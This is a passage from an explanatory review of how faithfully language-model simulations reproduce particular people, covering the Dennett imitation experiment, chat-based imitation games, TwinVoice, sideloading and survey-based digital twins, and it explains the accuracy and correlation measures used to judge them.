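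A model of a reviewer would also have less complete records of each case. A chess model is given the same board position as the player. Its input omits the player's mood and includes at most a rating for the opponent, but it contains nearly everything that should affect the move. A reviewer may have turned down an application partly because of something she heard at a conference, and a model given only the file would have to account for her verdict without that information.

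## The language model trained to write as Daniel Dennett

A model's answer to a philosophical question is harder to score than a predicted chess move, which either matches the player's move or doesn't. The answer could match the philosopher's conclusion but not the argument, or match only the style. One solution is to test whether people who know the philosopher's work can tell the real answer from the model's. Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser tried this with Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher known for his books on consciousness and free will, in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023).

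The researchers took GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, and trained it further on millions of words of Dennett's writing. Dennett and the model then answered the same ten questions, including whether human beings have free will and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. The researchers kept four of the model's answers to each question, selecting them by a rule that matched their length to Dennett's, not by quality. The test therefore used the model's ordinary output, and judges could not identify Dennett's answer by looking for the longest one.

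Dennett wrote his answers for the experiment, so the model could not have memorised them. But he had been publishing on the same subjects for decades, so the model could do well by restating his views. A model of the foundation's reviewer would have to judge applications she had never written about.

Judges saw all five answers to a question and tried to identify Dennett's, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers had predicted that experts on his work would get 80% right.

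| Judges | Number of people | Questions each | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett's work | 25 | 10 | 51% |
| Readers of Eric Schwitzgebel's philosophy blog | 302 | 10 | 48% |
| Ordinary online participants | 98 | 5 | 24% |

No expert identified Dennett's answer to all ten questions. On two questions, one about free will and the other about robots with beliefs, the experts picked one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's.

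The experts got about half the questions right. They had to pick Dennett's answer from a set that included four machine answers, so guessing would have been right only 20% of the time. There are two simple ways to estimate how often they would have picked his answer over a single machine answer. If they recognised his answer to some questions and guessed the rest, they recognised it on 39% of questions and would have been right 69% of the time. If they instead picked each answer with a probability proportional to its plausibility, they found Dennett's about four times as plausible as a typical machine answer and would have been right 81% of the time.

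### Fooled by a good answer

The question about robots was the hardest for the experts. Dennett replied that the smart machines people had built so far had no beliefs, because they couldn't act on them, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs was still to "have a baby". One of the model's answers was that some robots already have beliefs and that the roboticist Rodney Brooks's group at MIT is building such robots.

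These answers disagree about whether existing machines have beliefs, so a judge who chose the machine's answer attributed to Dennett a view that his own answer rejected. The mistake was reasonable, because Dennett had long argued that we can attribute beliefs to anything whose behaviour we can predict by doing so, and a reader of his books might well expect him to include some robots.

A judge can also pick out Dennett's answer for reasons that have little to do with his thinking. Dennett knew the philosophers David Chalmers and Jerry Fodor, so a judge familiar with his manner might look for "Dave" or "Jerry" without weighing the argument. That judge could tell Dennett's answers from those of a model that reproduced all his opinions but used surnames.

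In Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, Dennett calls most of the machine's answers "pretty good", though he thought a few were nonsense or got his views completely wrong. He said a few of the best "say something I would sign on to without further ado". His approval is a different standard from the one the judges used, and in some ways a better one, because he knew what he thought. But he could sign on to an answer he would never have given himself, so a match between the model's answer and his own on a discriminating case would be clearer evidence of fidelity.

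Eric Schwitzgebel told Vice that his team "didn't create another Daniel Dennett" and that the quiz was not a Turing test. He suggested that in a better Turing test, someone who understands chatbots would have an extended discussion with one. Judges in the quiz could not ask follow-up questions, which might have exposed answers with no developed view behind them.

### Friends who can answer back

Later studies used newer models to imitate private individuals in live chats with people who knew them. In *IMPersona*, Shi, Jimenez and colleagues (2025) built models of 12 people. Each of 114 acquaintances had several three-minute chats, some with the real person and some with a model, and judged after each one whether they had been talking to the person they knew or to an AI.

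The acquaintances accepted the real person 71% of the time and the best model 44% of the time. The best model was a small open one, trained on the person's messages and equipped with a system for looking up their memories. Larger models given only a sample of messages and the same kind of memory system did worse. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 25% of the time, and GPT-4o only 5%.

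Shi and colleagues describe GPT-4o's replies as overly polished and professional, and the prompted models as too enthusiastic. An acquaintance could recognise such a reply as a machine's without considering whether it resembled a friend's, so we can't conclude that GPT-4o knew much less about the people.

In *Who are you?*, Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem by hiding that an AI was involved. Their Personal Imitation Game works much like the Cardiff one, except that the judge has up to ten minutes to tell a particular friend from somebody imitating that friend. For the machine version, one of the researchers supplied an archive of 434,085 messages, a personality test, a description of his writing style and a 2,400-word autobiography. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro received the last three, along with relevant passages that a search program selected from the archive.

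Twenty of the researcher's friends took part, and they chose him over the machine in 13 of 20 games. In another ten games, the machine played against a friend who was imitating him, and the judge chose the machine in seven. When groups of friends played without a machine, judges identified the right person in 17 of 30 games. None of these three results is statistically distinguishable from guessing.

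A game in which friends have trouble recognising each other is a weak test of a machine. The researchers had discouraged personal questions and set topics such as rescuing a baby elephant from the roof of a skyscraper. In interviews afterwards, players mostly said they had relied on wording, typing habits and signs that someone was organised or sociable. They rarely mentioned values or preferences, which matter more to how a person makes decisions.

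Judges who found fault with the machine often complained that it overdid the style. It used too many emojis, and near the beginning it used a catchphrase that the researcher saves for the end of a conversation. One judge called the other players incompetent and became suspicious when one of them ignored the remark, because the real researcher "would've pushed back". That clue was about the researcher's behaviour rather than his phrasing. The machine may have ignored the remark partly because its instructions told it to stay on topic.

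None of these results shows what the best models of late 2026 can do. Gemini 1.5 Pro was already obsolete when Wellyanto and colleagues published, and the study of a volunteer's messages by Guo and colleagues has a similar limitation. Guo and colleagues also found that the simulated replies resembled the volunteer's more closely as the researchers added up to about eight years of message history, but that adding older messages slightly reduced the resemblance. A better model might not solve this problem. Dennett's writings covered half a century, so a model trained on all of them might give opinions he had since dropped.

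### How much a judge can tell

To compare tests like these, Brunet proposes measuring a judge's distinguishing advantage. For a choice between the real person and a clone, it is

distinguishing advantage = |2 × accuracy − 1|

A judge's advantage is zero if the judge is right half the time and one if the judge is always right. Brunet defines the clone's indiscernibility as one minus this advantage. The proposal is conceptual and includes no experiment of its own.

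The vertical bars make the result positive, so a judge who is always wrong also has an advantage of one. This makes sense because a judge must be able to tell the two apart to be reliably wrong. In the study by Guo and colleagues, strangers saw a difference but drew the wrong conclusion from it, ranking one simulation above the volunteer's real replies significantly more often than below them.

The table below puts the earlier results on this scale. The figures for Dennett are ranges because the two ways of converting a five-way choice into a two-way one give different results. For the study by Shi and colleagues, accuracy is the average of the rates at which judges accepted the real person and rejected the model.

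| What judges had to tell apart | Accuracy | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Dennett and GPT-3, experts | 69–81% | 0.39–0.61 |
| Dennett and GPT-3, ordinary participants | 53–56% | 0.05–0.12 |
| An acquaintance and the best prompted model | 73% | 0.46 |
| An acquaintance and the best trained model | 63% | 0.26 |
| A friend and the machine in the Personal Imitation Game | 65% | 0.30 |

Small studies exaggerate the advantage, because chance moves accuracy above or below 50% and the formula counts either deviation as an advantage. If 20 judges tossed coins, their measured advantage would average about 0.18, so the 0.30 in the last row is less impressive than it looks.

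The score depends on the judge and the test as well as the clone. Brunet distinguishes the average judge's advantage from the best judge's. If nine of the reviewer's colleagues could only guess which reports were hers and a tenth always knew, the average advantage would be 0.1 and the best would be 1. The foundation could use the average to estimate how many people couldn't tell the model's reports from hers, but the tenth colleague has found a real difference, and it would be worth asking what it is.

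Longer contact should also help a judge, but Brunet points out that ten exchanges over six months and ten thousand in a week are different tests. More exchanges give the clone more chances to contradict itself, while a longer period may reveal that events don't change it as they would change a person. Brunet conjectures that style is enough to fool strangers for a few minutes, that memory matters more in longer conversations, and that close friends would eventually notice that the clone wasn't changing. Brunet knows of no study that has tested the last part by having judges deal with a clone for weeks or months.

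The Dennett experiment also shows why Brunet distinguishes resembling a particular person from seeming human. The ordinary participants were unlikely to know Dennett's work, so they were trying to pick the answer written by a human philosopher. Their low score is evidence that GPT-3 could write like some philosopher, but almost none that it could write like Dennett.

### Scoring opinions and style separately

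A single advantage figure doesn't show which differences from the person revealed the clone. *TwinVoice* (Du, Guo and colleagues, 2025) divides imitation into six capabilities. Three concern content (keeping to the person's opinions, remembering facts about them and reasoning as they do) and three concern expression (word choice, tone and sentence structure).

The material came from a Chinese microblog, the messaging service Telegram and the characters of eight novels. A model received a sample of somebody's earlier messages or speech and had to pick, from four options, that person's real reply to something new. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

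| Model | Microblog | Telegram | Novels | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34.9% | 41.2% | 66.3% | 47.5% |
| GPT-5 | 46.9% | 77.4% | 89.4% | 71.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.9% | 84.4% | 90.2% | 76.2% |

The microblog scores are probably the most informative, because the three wrong options were other users' real replies to similar posts, so the model had to tell one person from another. Language models wrote the wrong options for the novels and, according to one of the paper's two descriptions, for Telegram. In those settings, a model could do well by noticing which option a machine had not written. The microblog scores are lower, but this may not be why, since the settings differ in other ways too.

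The models found it harder to write a reply than to choose one. When GPT-5 compared a model's reply with the three wrong options, it chose even the best model's reply as the closest to the person less than half the time. GPT-5 also rated how similar each reply was to the real one in opinion, logic and style, and no model averaged more than 2.13 out of 5.

Models did best on word choice and opinions, and worst on tone and memory. The score for opinions may overstate how well models reproduce a person's judgement, because Du and colleagues did not score the opinion in each reply separately. Annotators labelled each item with the capability it mainly tested, and the score for opinions combines the results on all items with that label. A model could get such an item right by recognising the person's vocabulary.

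The choice of items also made the task easier. Du and colleagues kept the 2,000 clearest of about 8,000 microblog items, favouring those where the user's past posts resembled the real reply much more than they resembled any wrong option. This removed ambiguous questions, but also many replies that were out of character. Predicting those would be better evidence that a model understands how the person decides.

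Du and colleagues conclude that models still perform well below humans, but they compared the two directly on only 50 microblog items. GPT-5 got 60% right and a majority vote of three annotators got 66%, a difference of three items. The annotators also worked from the posts, so their score doesn't show how well a friend of the user would have done.

### When the person corrects the model

People usually know their own opinions best, so some enthusiasts build a model of a living person by having that person correct it. They call this sideloading, after an idea in Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*. Alexey Turchin, a Russian transhumanist who has modelled himself this way, began with a list of facts about his life, ordered by how well they predict his behaviour. He then added diaries for the model to consult and chat logs for it to imitate.

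Turchin then questions the model and corrects its mistakes. He adds the right fact when it gets one wrong, and an example of his style or an instruction such as "be less rude" when it doesn't sound like him. In mid-2024 he estimated that it got 70% of facts and 20% of what he calls "vibe" right, and that it had almost no original insights. Models have improved greatly since then, so the scores are out of date, but the scoring method has problems that a better model won't fix.

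Turchin knows which questions he is likely to ask and has already written down many of the answers, so his usual questions are not held-out cases. He estimates that the model has perhaps 70% of his important memories but only 10% of everything he could write down, so it will seem more complete when he tests it than when somebody else does.

Approving an answer is also easier than predicting it. Turchin once asked his model what he would tell readers of a website, and he was unsure whether he would have given the same answer. Another time, the model traced his interest in transhumanism to events at his kindergarten. He found the explanation logical, though he had never thought of it before. It may have been a real insight or just a good story, and we can't tell which from his agreement.

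The foundation could easily make this mistake with its reviewer. Suppose she would approve 80% of the model's reports when they recommend funding, because they are well argued, and 70% when they recommend rejection. If the model chose its recommendations by tossing a coin, she would approve 75% of its reports, but its recommendations would match the verdicts she would have reached on her own only half the time. To avoid this, she would have to give her verdict before seeing the model's.

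Repeatedly correcting the model might also change the person. Turchin cites research suggesting that conversations with chatbots can create false memories, and worries that long use of a sideload could alter how its subject remembers and speaks. The model would then become more accurate partly because the person had become more like it.

When the subject is dead, friends and relatives have to correct the model. In early 2026 Turchin began building a model of a friend, a Russian researcher who had died in 2022, from about 4,000 pages of messages, scientific papers and recollections. The friend's mother agreed to the project and contributed memories. Some close friends felt that they recognised him in the model, and one praised the accuracy of its style, slang and interests, which are the qualities that surface imitation reproduces best.

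After each conversation, the program updates a file of facts that overrides the original archive. It gives extra weight to six trusted people, whose corrections can fix real mistakes. But when one of them later recognises the dead man in a reply, they may be recognising something they told the program. The builders could get better evidence by testing whether the model predicts his decisions in held-out messages.

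Sideloading's supporters have a reasonable case for involving the person being modelled. That person can supply private memories and opinions that no archive contains, and can notice errors their friends would miss. A sideload is also a set of readable files, so its builder can trace a mistake to a particular line and later move the files to a better model. Turchin's sideload once corrected a wrong name in a transcript of his old diary, while the same kind of model without his personal files left the error in. That comparison had a generic baseline, but it tested the model's knowledge of his life rather than its ability to reproduce his judgement.

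One practitioner, who runs a personal replica on Google's Gemini 2.5, has proposed making digital copies of AI alignment researchers, mainly Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argues that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. A team of copies would question each version of a new model during its training and look for dangerous surprises. The practitioner expected no brilliant insights from the models of 2025 and does not see the copies as a substitute for solving alignment, but they might take over some routine evaluation and gain some time.

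A copy of Yudkowsky could be useful without being faithful if it found dangers, but the reason to copy him in particular is that he might object to something other researchers would accept. A language model that has read his essays can already repeat his published objections. To test whether the copy adds anything, Yudkowsky could write down his concerns about a new training method before seeing the copy's. Somebody could then count how many of his concerns the copy raised but the same language model, without his personal data, missed.

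## Simulations of 1,052 Americans from interviews and surveys

The live-chat studies copied at most a dozen people, and judges could be influenced by the wording of replies. Park and colleagues simulated 1,052 American adults and compared each simulation's answers to multiple-choice survey questions with the person's own answers, so tone could not affect the score. The participants also retook the surveys two weeks later, which gave the study a measure of how consistently people repeat their own answers. The chat studies lacked this measure.

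*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, the 2024 version of the paper, used GPT-4o and reported the project's best-known result, that the simulations reproduced people's survey answers 85% as accurately as the people themselves did two weeks later. The 85% is a normalised accuracy, not the share of answers that the simulations got right. A university news article, Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1,052 Individuals’ Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* (2025), said that a personality could be "captured and brought to life inside an artificial mind".

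In November 2026 Park and colleagues revised the paper, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for the main simulations and putting the raw figures first. Three of them have founded a company, Simile, that develops simulations of human behaviour. The researchers designed the study, collected the data and did the first analyses before the company was founded, and made the revisions afterwards.

### What the participants did

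Each participant began with a spoken interview of about two hours. An AI system read out scripted questions and chose its own follow-ups. The script came from the American Voices Project, which interviews Americans about their lives. Park and colleagues chose it because outsiders had written it, so nobody could have tailored it to the tests. It starts with the story of the person's life and goes on to family, work, health, money, politics and religion. The average participant said about 6,500 words.

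The participants then answered the core questions of the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey of attitudes and circumstances, and a 44-item personality questionnaire. They also played five economic games for real money and took part in five published experiments.

Opus 5.5 then answered the same questions as each person would, given one of several kinds of information:

- a demographic description (age, gender, race, ideology and party);
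- a paragraph the person had written about themselves;
- the person's other survey answers;
- the interview transcript;
- the transcript and the other survey answers together.

Some GSS questions nearly repeated questions from the interview, such as whether the participant's mother had worked for pay for at least a year. Park and colleagues screened all 54,694 pairs of a survey question and an interview question and dropped 27 of the 177 survey questions from the test. If they had kept those 27, the simulations built from interviews would have scored 72.4% instead of 69.4%.

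People also volunteer answers to questions they haven't been asked. Opus 5.5 read 200 of the transcripts and found that people had stated their answers to about a tenth of the remaining questions, and had stated or implied them for 41%. For example, someone who mentions being "on disability for about 17 years" implies that they have no supervisor at work. People stated or implied 70% of their answers about facts and behaviour, but only 26% of those about politics. Even where a transcript neither stated nor clearly implied the answer, the interview simulations were 5 points more accurate than the demographic ones, so the interview simulations were doing more than looking up answers.

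### From 92% to 67%

The table shows accuracy on the 150 remaining GSS questions, with the two adjusted scores worked out from it.

| Source of the answers | Accuracy | Normalised accuracy | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sample's commonest answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Survey answers | 69.3% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
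| Open model trained on other participants | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

For the simulations given both the interview and the survey answers, normalised accuracy is 72.8 ÷ 79.5, or 92%, against 75% for the commonest answer. The share of the gap closed is

(72.8 − 59.3) ÷ (79.5 − 59.3) = 13.5 ÷ 20.2 = 67%

The choice of scale changes how good the older simulations look. On these 150 questions, GPT-4o with the interviews scored 65.6%. That is a normalised accuracy of about 83%, close to the well-known 85%, but GPT-4o closed only 31% of the gap. Progress also looks smaller in normalised accuracy, which rose from 83% to 87% between GPT-4o and Opus 5.5, while the share of the gap closed rose from 31% to 50%.

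Brunet compares the 2024 figure with about 70% for simulations built from demographics, and concludes that an interview adds roughly 15 points. In the revised results, the difference is 11 points of normalised accuracy. On the other scale, simulations built from demographics close 5% of the gap, and those built from interviews close half of it.

Even the 67% is probably too high, because the simulations' survey information came from the same sitting as the answers they had to predict. People may read a scale differently from day to day, and a model can pick up that day's reading from their other answers. When Park and colleagues scored the simulations against the second round of answers, accuracy fell by 0.9 points for those given the interview, 1.6 for those given the survey answers, and 2.1, to 70.7%, for those given both. These scores are fairer to compare with retest agreement, which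 also compares answers given two weeks apart. If the most common answer still scored about 59%, the simulations given both would close about 56% of the gap.

Some survey questions were also closely related. When the model predicted whether a participant thought sex before marriage was wrong, its input could include the participant's answer about sex between people aged 14 to 16. In an earlier analysis of 100 participants with GPT-4o, survey simulations scored 64.3% when the input left out only the question being predicted, and 60.2% when it left out that question's whole block. The foundation would have the same problem if it tested its model on an application when the reviewer had judged an earlier draft.

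Park and colleagues trained the open model in the table, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the test questions. It also needed the personal information, because the same training with only demographics gave 62.2%. Decision trees, a conventional statistical method, reached 72.6% when fitted to the survey answers and demographics, about the same as Opus 5.5 with both sources. They also learned from other people's answers, and needed about 200 per question to reach 70%. The foundation has only one reviewer, so it has no other people's judgements of the same applications to train on.

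### Answers that a generic model would get wrong

Many survey questions have an answer that most people would give, so overall accuracy is a poor measure of how well a simulation predicts the answers that set a person apart. Park and colleagues also ran Opus 5.5 with no information about the person, as a generic baseline. The demographic simulations agreed with this baseline 75% of the time and with the real person 61% of the time. When the simulations used the interview and survey answers, agreement with the baseline was 64% and agreement with the real person was 73%.

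The richer simulations therefore departed from the generic answer on 36% of questions and matched the person on 67% of those, or about 24% of all questions. The generic answer differed from the person's on roughly 43% of questions, so the simulations gave the person's own answer in a little over half of those cases, which is respectable but well below 92%.

The gain did not depend on how the participants talked. When Park and colleagues replaced the transcripts with bullet-point summaries, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 68.7%. When they deleted a random 80% of the questions and replies in each interview, accuracy was still 67.1%. Apparently a fairly small amount of information about a person's life and opinions accounts for most of the accuracy, and the second hour of the interview adds little for questions of this kind.

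### Personality scores

The personality questionnaire measures five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. When the model predicted a trait, it did not see the person's answers to questions about that trait. Park and colleagues correlated each person's five scores with the five that the simulation predicted. The average correlation was 0.73 when the model was given demographics and 0.86 when it was given the interview and survey answers. When people retook the questionnaire, their two sets of scores had an average correlation of 0.95.

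These correlations look high partly because most people's profiles have a similar shape. The demographic simulations reached 0.73, but their average error was 0.65 on a five-point scale, the same as if everybody had been given the sample's average scores. Simulations based on the interview and survey answers had an average error of 0.47. When participants were retested, their scores differed from their original ones by an average of 0.30, so the richer information closed about half of the gap between the demographic simulations' error and the retest difference.

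Correlating across people is a harder test because the model has to predict which participants are more extraverted than others. The correlation averaged 0.56 for the interview simulations and 0.86 for the retest.

### Distortions that shrank and one that didn't

A set of simulations can be fairly accurate about individuals and still misrepresent them as a group. Park and colleagues measured eight such distortions that other researchers had reported, six of which are in the table.

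| Measure | Demographics | Interview and survey answers | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of answers, relative to the participants' | 0.70 | 0.87 | 1 |
| Typical error in a question's average, in standard deviations | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Average correlation between two questions | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.12 |
| Average correlation between attitudes and ideology | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Size of experimental effects, relative to the participants' | 8.2 | 4.9 | 1 |
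| Excess towards the choices that earn most in the games | 0.042 | 0.043 | 0.013 |

Richer information closed between 46% and 64% of the gap on seven of the eight measures, and none of it on the eighth. None of the seven distortions disappeared, so a researcher who used the effects in the interview simulations to plan experiments would recruit 3 to 20 people per condition for studies that need 21 to 145.

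The ideology row is the most worrying for a model of one person. Real people hold combinations of views that don't fit their politics, and the simulations removed some of these. A model can easily reproduce a conservative's support for legal abortion if she mentions it in the interview. If she doesn't, the model is likely to infer from her politics that she opposes it, and so get wrong an opinion that sets her apart from other conservatives.

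The simulations were also more consistent than the participants, giving the same answer to 95% of the GSS questions when run twice, compared with 80% for the participants two weeks apart. When Park and colleagues asked for probabilities instead of single answers, the probabilities were well calibrated, meaning that answers given a 70% chance were right about 70% of the time. The demographic simulations scored 0.03 and the richest ones 0.28 on a skill score where one is a perfect forecast and zero is the score for predicting the whole sample's mix of answers for everybody. So the model has some information about how unsure a person's answer is, which its single answers don't show.

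### Five games for real money

In the dictator game, a participant divides $5 with a stranger who has no say. In the trust game, the first player has $3 and can send some of it to a second player, who receives three times the amount sent and decides how much to return. Participants played both roles, which count as two games. In the public goods game, four people with $4 each can contribute to a pot, which is doubled and shared equally. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each earn $6 if both cooperate and $4 if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player earns $2 and the other earns $8. One randomly chosen game determined everybody's bonus.

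Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the absolute error.

| Source of the prediction | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.39 |
| Interview and survey answers | 0.29 |
| The sample's average choice | 0.28 |
| Demographics | 0.27 |
| Open model trained on others' choices, with demographics | 0.25 |
| Open model trained on others' choices, with interview and survey answers | 0.24 |
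| The same people two weeks later | 0.21 |

The differences between the Opus 5.5 simulations are not statistically significant, so the extra information probably didn't hurt. But a two-hour interview and about 200 survey answers didn't help either, and predicting the average for everyone worked just as well.

The obvious explanation is that people's accounts of themselves leave out whatever drives these choices. No participant said in the interview how they would play, and Opus 5.5 found some basis for inferring it in only 5.5% of cases. But the script has questions about debts and savings and none about sharing money with strangers, so it is unclear whether participants could have said anything useful if asked. Park and colleagues suggest giving people hypothetical choices about dividing money, which would help answer this.

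They also blame the model, which they think plays too rationally. The results only partly support this. In the public goods game, each dollar contributed returns 50 cents to the contributor, and the richest simulations contributed less than people did, 56% of their money compared with 74%. In the trust game, however, each dollar sent brought back about $1.41 on average, so sending everything would have earned the most. People sent 68% and the simulations 52%. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting always pays more, yet the demographic simulations cooperated 98% of the time and people only 64%.

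When given no information about the person, Opus 5.5 sent half, contributed half and always cooperated. These choices look more conventional than calculated, and the simulations seem to have stayed near them regardless of whom they were imitating. The measure of "hyper-rationality" misses much of this because it counts only errors in the direction of higher earnings. If errors in both directions count, the interview and survey answers closed 42% of the gap in average choices, with nearly all of that reduction in the prisoner's dilemma.

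That improvement made individual predictions worse. With the interviews, the simulations cooperated 75% of the time, which is closer to the true 64% than 98% is. But they had little idea who the defectors were. A model that predicts cooperation for everybody is wrong about 36% of people. One that picks 75% of people at random to cooperate is wrong about

0.75 × 0.36 + 0.25 × 0.64 = 43%

of them. The interview simulations were wrong 40% of the time and the demographic ones 37%.

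Correlations across people suggest that the simulations missed much of what was predictable in the games. Within each game, participants' choices correlated at 0.44 on average with their choices two weeks later, so a model that captured everything stable about them could have reached about 0.66. The simulations reached 0.11 when given the interview and survey answers and 0.04 when given demographics. The room for improvement looks smaller when measured by error. Participants made the same choice two weeks later only 53% of the time, and their retest error of 0.21 is not far below the 0.25 that the trained open model reached by giving everybody the same answer in each game.

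The open model helps to separate these explanations. It was trained on how other participants played, so it didn't have to rely on a language model's conventional choices, and after training its predictions were if anything too generous. Any useful information in the interviews and surveys that Opus 5.5's bias was blocking should have helped the trained model, but the interviews and surveys reduced its error by only 0.01. On the GSS, the same information raised accuracy by 13 points. Missing information therefore best explains why no model could tell the generous participants from the selfish ones, while the bias in Opus 5.5 explains why it did worse than a model that made the same prediction for everyone. However, a model penalised for each wrong answer tends to predict the typical answer for everybody when its evidence is weak, so a faint signal in the interviews could have gone unused.

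### What a survey answer leaves out

Brunet calls this study the strongest evidence so far on fidelity to a particular person, but says it deliberately measures only a narrow part of that fidelity. A survey answer is a real sample of a person's judgement, and 150 of them cover more of a person's outlook than any earlier test. But 35 of the questions are about facts and behaviour, such as whether the person has a supervisor, and 18 ask people to describe themselves. The other 97 ask about political, social and moral attitudes. On the 67 political questions, the best simulations matched people's answers 71% of the time. Predictions from demographics matched 62% of the time, and people matched their own earlier answers 78% of the time when retested.

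Most of these attitudes are opinions the person already held or could form quickly. Each question fits in a sentence and lists the possible answers. Nobody has to read a long document, notice that something is missing from it or decide which of its faults matters. A simulation of the foundation's reviewer might well predict whether she thinks the government spends too little on science, but the foundation could learn almost nothing from that about which of two chemistry projects she would fund.

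The survey also differs from Goldberg's study, in which each clinician judged 861 versions of one problem. In the GSS, each participant answers 150 different questions, and the details of a question hardly ever vary. The five experiments did vary the details, for example by making a nursing-home worker's harmful act deliberate or accidental, but in most of them each participant saw only one version. Those experiments can show how responses differ on average between versions, but not whether a given participant would have changed their mind. This matters because a reviewer's skill consists largely of knowing which details should change her judgement.

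## Columbia's digital twins faced with new questions

The General Social Survey has repeated many of its questions for decades, so a language model may already have learned how Americans tend to answer them. Researchers at Columbia Business School tested digital twins on a much wider range of questions, including some they had written for the tests.

The twins came from Twin-2K-500, a public dataset that Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Database Report*. Its 2,058 American participants each spent about two and a half hours on four rounds of surveys. They answered 14 demographic questions, 279 about personality, 85 that tested cognitive abilities and 34 about economic preferences. They also took part in a pricing survey and classic experiments on biases in judgement. One person's record is about 128,000 characters long.

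For *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) preregistered 19 further studies and ran them with 1,784 people from this panel. They then gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 each participant's record and asked it to answer the same questions as that person would. The studies covered 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share an article or apply for a job. *Science Advances* published a revised version in 2026, which Scimex summarised for the public in *AI 'digital twins' are just 'funhouse mirrors'*.

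| Information given to GPT-4.1 | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

### What an accuracy of 75% means

The twins did not get three-quarters of the answers right. Peng and colleagues define accuracy by distance:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between the twin's answer and the person's ÷ length of the scale)

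An accuracy of 0.748 means the twins missed by about a quarter of the scale on average, or 1.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7. This is easy to achieve, since guessing the midpoint of a slider every time would score 0.75 if people's answers were spread evenly along it.

Giving the model a person's full record improved accuracy by only 0.002 over giving it demographics alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. The improvement over giving it no personal information was 0.014. When participants repeated some of the original Twin-2K-500 questions, their retest agreement on the same measure was 0.817. If their agreement on the new questions would have been similar, the twins closed about 17% of the gap between the model with no personal information and the retest.

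*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) compares the twins with a tougher generic baseline, which predicts each participant's answer by averaging the other participants' answers to the same question. On 133 of the new outcomes, this baseline scored 0.769 and the twins 0.758. On the original questions, the baseline scored 75.6%, the twins 72.7% and the participants' own retest 81.6%. The twins' normalised accuracy on those questions is 89%, but the baseline's is 93%. Because the twins score below the baseline, their share of the gap closed is negative. However, the baseline needs other people's answers to each question, so a researcher could not use it for an entirely new question.

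### Ranking people correctly but missing their answers

The correlations in the table show whether, for each outcome, people whose twins gave higher answers also gave higher answers themselves. When Peng and colleagues gave the model no personal information, the correlation was still 0.080, because participants saw different versions of some questions and the model's answers changed with the version. Giving it the full records raised the correlation to 0.197, so the records did help the model to tell people apart.

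An invented example shows how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. Five people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and two models predict their answers.

| Person | Own answer | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ben | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Cara | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Dev | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Eve | 6 | 4 | 7 |
| **Average error** | | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| **Accuracy** | | 0.80 | 0.80 |
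| **Correlation** | | 0 | 0.97 |

Model A gives everybody the same answer, so it doesn't distinguish Ann from Eve. Its correlation is strictly undefined, but Peng and colleagues count such cases as zero. Model B ranks people in nearly the right order, but its predictions are all too high. A researcher who noticed this could subtract one point from each prediction, and then only Ann's would be wrong. Shifting Model A's predictions in the same way would still leave them the same for everybody.

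One outcome was how strongly people felt they lacked control. Twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.105 with the participants' answers and an accuracy of 0.892. Giving them the full records raised the correlation to 0.555 but accuracy only to 0.907. Accuracy was already high because most people's answers were close together, which left little room for improvement.

The twins also differed from one another more than their information justified. Ahn and colleagues found that the twins' answers to a typical question were 63% as spread out as the people's. With a correlation of about 0.2, this implies that when two twins' answers differ by one point, the two people's answers differ by only about a third of a point on average. The extra detail in the full records moved the twins' answers away from the typical one, but often too far or in the wrong direction, so the gains and losses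 in accuracy nearly cancelled.

### Why correlations across questions are higher

Correlating one person's answers across questions gives higher figures, as it did for Park and colleagues' personality scores, because most people's answers follow a similar pattern.

The foundation would have this problem because it has only one reviewer and would have to correlate her ratings across applications. Suppose reviewers in general would give three applications 8, 5 and 2, and she gives them 7, 6 and 2. A model that repeats the general ratings would correlate with hers at 0.94 without using any information about her. Her individual judgement shows in how her ratings differ from the general ones (−1, +1 and 0), and the model doesn't predict those differences.

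For each participant in the new studies, Ahn and colleagues correlated the person's answers across questions with their twin's. The correlation averaged 0.350, lower than the 0.415 obtained by using the other participants' average answers instead. When Ahn and colleagues subtracted the average answer to each question from both the people's and the twins' answers, the twins accounted for only 4.4% of the remaining variance.

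In the original dataset, people had answered the same questions twice, and 61.2% of the variance in those differences from the average was stable rather than noise, while the twins accounted for 5.3%.

Of the 61.2 percentage points in the stable part, 6.4 came from some people's general tendency to give higher answers than others to almost everything, and 54.8 came from people's reactions to particular questions. The twins recovered about a third of the general tendency but only a tenth of the particular reactions, while people's own earlier answers recovered 58% of those reactions. In the foundation's case, a similar model would reflect the reviewer's general strictness but rarely predict which applications she would judge strictly.

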